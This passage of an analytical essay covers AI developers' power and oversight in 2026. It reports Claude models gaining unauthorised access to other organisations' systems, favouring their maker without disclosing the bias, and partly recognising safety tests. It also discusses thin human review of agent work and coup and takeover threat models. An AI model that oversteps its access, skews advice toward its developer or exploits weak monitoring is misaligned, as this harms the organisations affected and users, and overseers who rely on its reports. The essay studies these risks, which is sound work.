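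In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in financial advice. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and their answers rarely disclosed this bias. OpenAI's GPT models showed no company bias on this question. When coding agents graded answers, however, Claude favoured those labelled as Claude's, and OpenAI's agent favoured those labelled as GPT's on one of the two sets of answers.

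Betley and colleagues stressed that many of the effects were small and that they had developed most of the tests on Claude, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. Neither study shows that anyone ordered the bias. A model might pick it up from its training data, or from instructions about its maker that had some other purpose. If models commonly favour their makers a little, auditors will find it harder to tell whether somebody put the favouritism there on purpose.

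### What developers promise about themselves

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, describing the character and values it wants the model to have. It includes the first of Davidson's proposed safeguards. The key passage, quoted in the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, and Anthropic adds: "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Anthropic also lists among the worst possible outcomes a seizure of power by a group of people using AI, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself".

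Anthropic reasons much as Davidson does, and wants Claude to be among those whose cooperation a plotter needs. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power stays subject to courts and elections, and whether anyone is acting in secret.

The Friendly AI writers made no comparable promise about their own conduct, apart from the limits Yudkowsky set for programmers in 2004. OpenAI had made a shorter promise in its 2018 charter, to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Finke and Casper looked for public statements by Google and Alibaba about conflicts of interest in their models and found none.

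Anthropic's promise has some gaps. The constitution covers its main public models, and the company says it trains some specialised models differently. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including retraining. If Anthropic itself commits extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping but should not deceive anyone, sabotage the work or resist retraining. Leaders who wanted an obedient model could therefore try to train the refusal out of it.

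Anthropic has a good reason for this rule. An AI that fights its makers whenever it considers them illegitimate would be very dangerous if its judgement were wrong. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a mature AI to correct its programmers, though he admitted he did not know what would happen if they had lied to it. Anthropic chose an AI that will refuse a bad order but won't stop the company from replacing it, which protects people better from a faulty AI than from a dishonest developer.

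Anthropic can also change the document. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was obviously too early to make amendments difficult, since the text is at best a second draft on very hard questions. He is probably right, but while amendments are easy, outsiders have to trust Anthropic to keep the passage about itself. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) complained that the language of constitutions can obscure who holds power over an AI's behaviour and who is accountable for it. Citizens can use a national constitution to challenge their government in court, whereas Claude's is only a statement of what the company intends.

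Training may not fully carry out that intention either. Anthropic wrote in the constitution that it did not want Claude to privilege the company's interests when helping users, yet both studies of favouritism found that Claude models favoured Anthropic. Joining a coup is very different from softening a news story, and Claude might refuse to do it much more reliably, but the studies are a reason to test whether it would refuse rather than rely on the written promise.

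Anthropic's published tests have mostly dealt with sabotage by AI models rather than misuse by their developer. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models posed no significant risk of sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. The report excluded threats "where intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role".

### Checks from outside

Staff who notice something wrong could refuse to take part or tell outsiders, and in 2003 Hibbard relied on such whistle-blowers. This safeguard depends on people still doing the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them. People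 still set the broad direction and approved the most important decisions.

Pistillo and colleagues were mainly worried that a misaligned AI would take advantage of this. But a plotter inside the company would also benefit, because fewer colleagues would see what his agents were doing. They noted that companies disclose such figures voluntarily and in different ways, and they wanted the US government to set a common standard.

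A dispute at OpenAI showed how hard it can be for outsiders to judge what happens inside a company. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

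The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. The public cannot tell from these accounts who was right. A company can have good reasons to limit what staff tell an evaluator, but a company with something to hide could give the same reasons.

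There is better evidence that outside evaluators are useful. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company found the problem itself, but it might not have looked again so soon without METR.

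Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested three Anthropic models, one of them a preview version, and found no case in which they sabotaged research to pursue aims of their own. Its staff noted that the models could partly recognise the safety tests as artificial. The tests also did not check whether a model would faithfully serve a dishonest developer.

On 18 November 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) listed the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February.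 These critics accused Anthropic of recklessness, not of planning to seize power. But the dropped commitments are also relevant to Anthropic's promises about power, because they show that a company can withdraw a commitment it made on its own.

The US government has more direct leverage. In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

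The government has therefore shown that it can stop a developer, which Brian Atkins had doubted in 2000. But Davidson and colleagues thought heads of state were as likely as company bosses to stage a coup, and they wanted legislatures and several independent institutions to have oversight as well as the executive branch. This arrangement gives the executive early access, which makes it harder for a company to seize power secretly but may make it easier for a president to do so.

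### Which takeover to fear

Yudkowsky and Soares still think the builder's identity makes no difference, because nobody can yet choose what a superintelligence will want. Industry leaders partly agree about the technical problem, and Pistillo and colleagues quote one as admitting that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

The best reply is that a coup does not require a superintelligence. An AI about as capable as good officers, hackers and administrators might be enough, and people may be able to control it fairly well. In the illustration with *s* and *m*, the chance of specifying values could be high for such a system and still close to zero for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a dictator who wins with the weaker system will probably go on to build a superintelligence, which will then kill everyone. On that view, a coup is another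 route to the disaster they predict, so they have a reason to help prevent one.

In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Davidson also argued that a person who seizes absolute power is likely to be unusually ruthless, whereas companies at least try to train AI systems to be kind and cooperative. However, if an AI takes over, its training has gone badly wrong, and its goals may include nothing that people value. Even a cruel ruler usually wants some people alive. Extinction also rules out recovery, though a ruler with tireless machines might stay in power far longer than earlier tyrants did.

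The two dangers also reinforce each other. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with weapons and sensitive work, and he will want to remove anyone who might report him. Those people could also have noticed if the AI was pursuing aims of its own. If it was, the plotter may already have done the hardest part of its takeover.

Other researchers expect people to lose influence without a coup or a rebellion. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Each company that replaces its staff, and each ministry that follows an AI's advice, may be acting sensibly. On this view, stopping every would-be dictator would not be enough to preserve people's influence.

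Someone who prioritises coups can reply that a slow decline leaves time for elections and new laws, while a coup could remove both within days. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that voters may have little power left by the time they agree that something is wrong. Both sides start from the fact that people have influence because others need their cooperation. An ambitious leader would also find it much easier to seize power once people had lost much of that influence.

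These priorities lead to different policies. People who mainly fear a misaligned AI often want fewer projects, or a single international one, because competition pushes developers to take risks. People who mainly fear a coup worry that a single project would give its leaders the exclusive access a plotter needs. A project under several governments, with outside auditors and no one person in command, might satisfy both groups, but nobody has yet shown that such a project could work.

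### The old questions in late 2026

Some of the questions raised on the early lists now have partial answers, and others have none.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| How can people stop an AI from becoming a tool of the group that built it? (LessWrong's FAQ discussion) | Partial answer. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse, but it can change both the rule and the model. |
| How would an inspector recognise a safe AI? (Hibbard's critics, 2003) | Partial answer. Auditors can find some hidden aims, most easily with access to weights and training data. |
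| Would whistle-blowers expose a dangerous project? (Hibbard, 2003) | Partial answer. Some staff do speak out, but AI agents now do much of the work. |
| Can anyone "use a god"? (Leitl, 2000) | No answer. People can direct today's AI systems fairly well, which may reveal little about a superintelligence. |
| Why would a team with white hats finish before one with black or grey hats? (Samantha Atkins, 2000) | No answer. |
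| Who will filter out the projects run by people like Dennis? (Yudkowsky, 2004) | No answer. Governments can block a company's model, but nobody has an agreed way to block a government's. |
| Would decent builders stay decent once they had unlimited power? (LessWrong, by 2012) | No answer, and no safe way to test it. |
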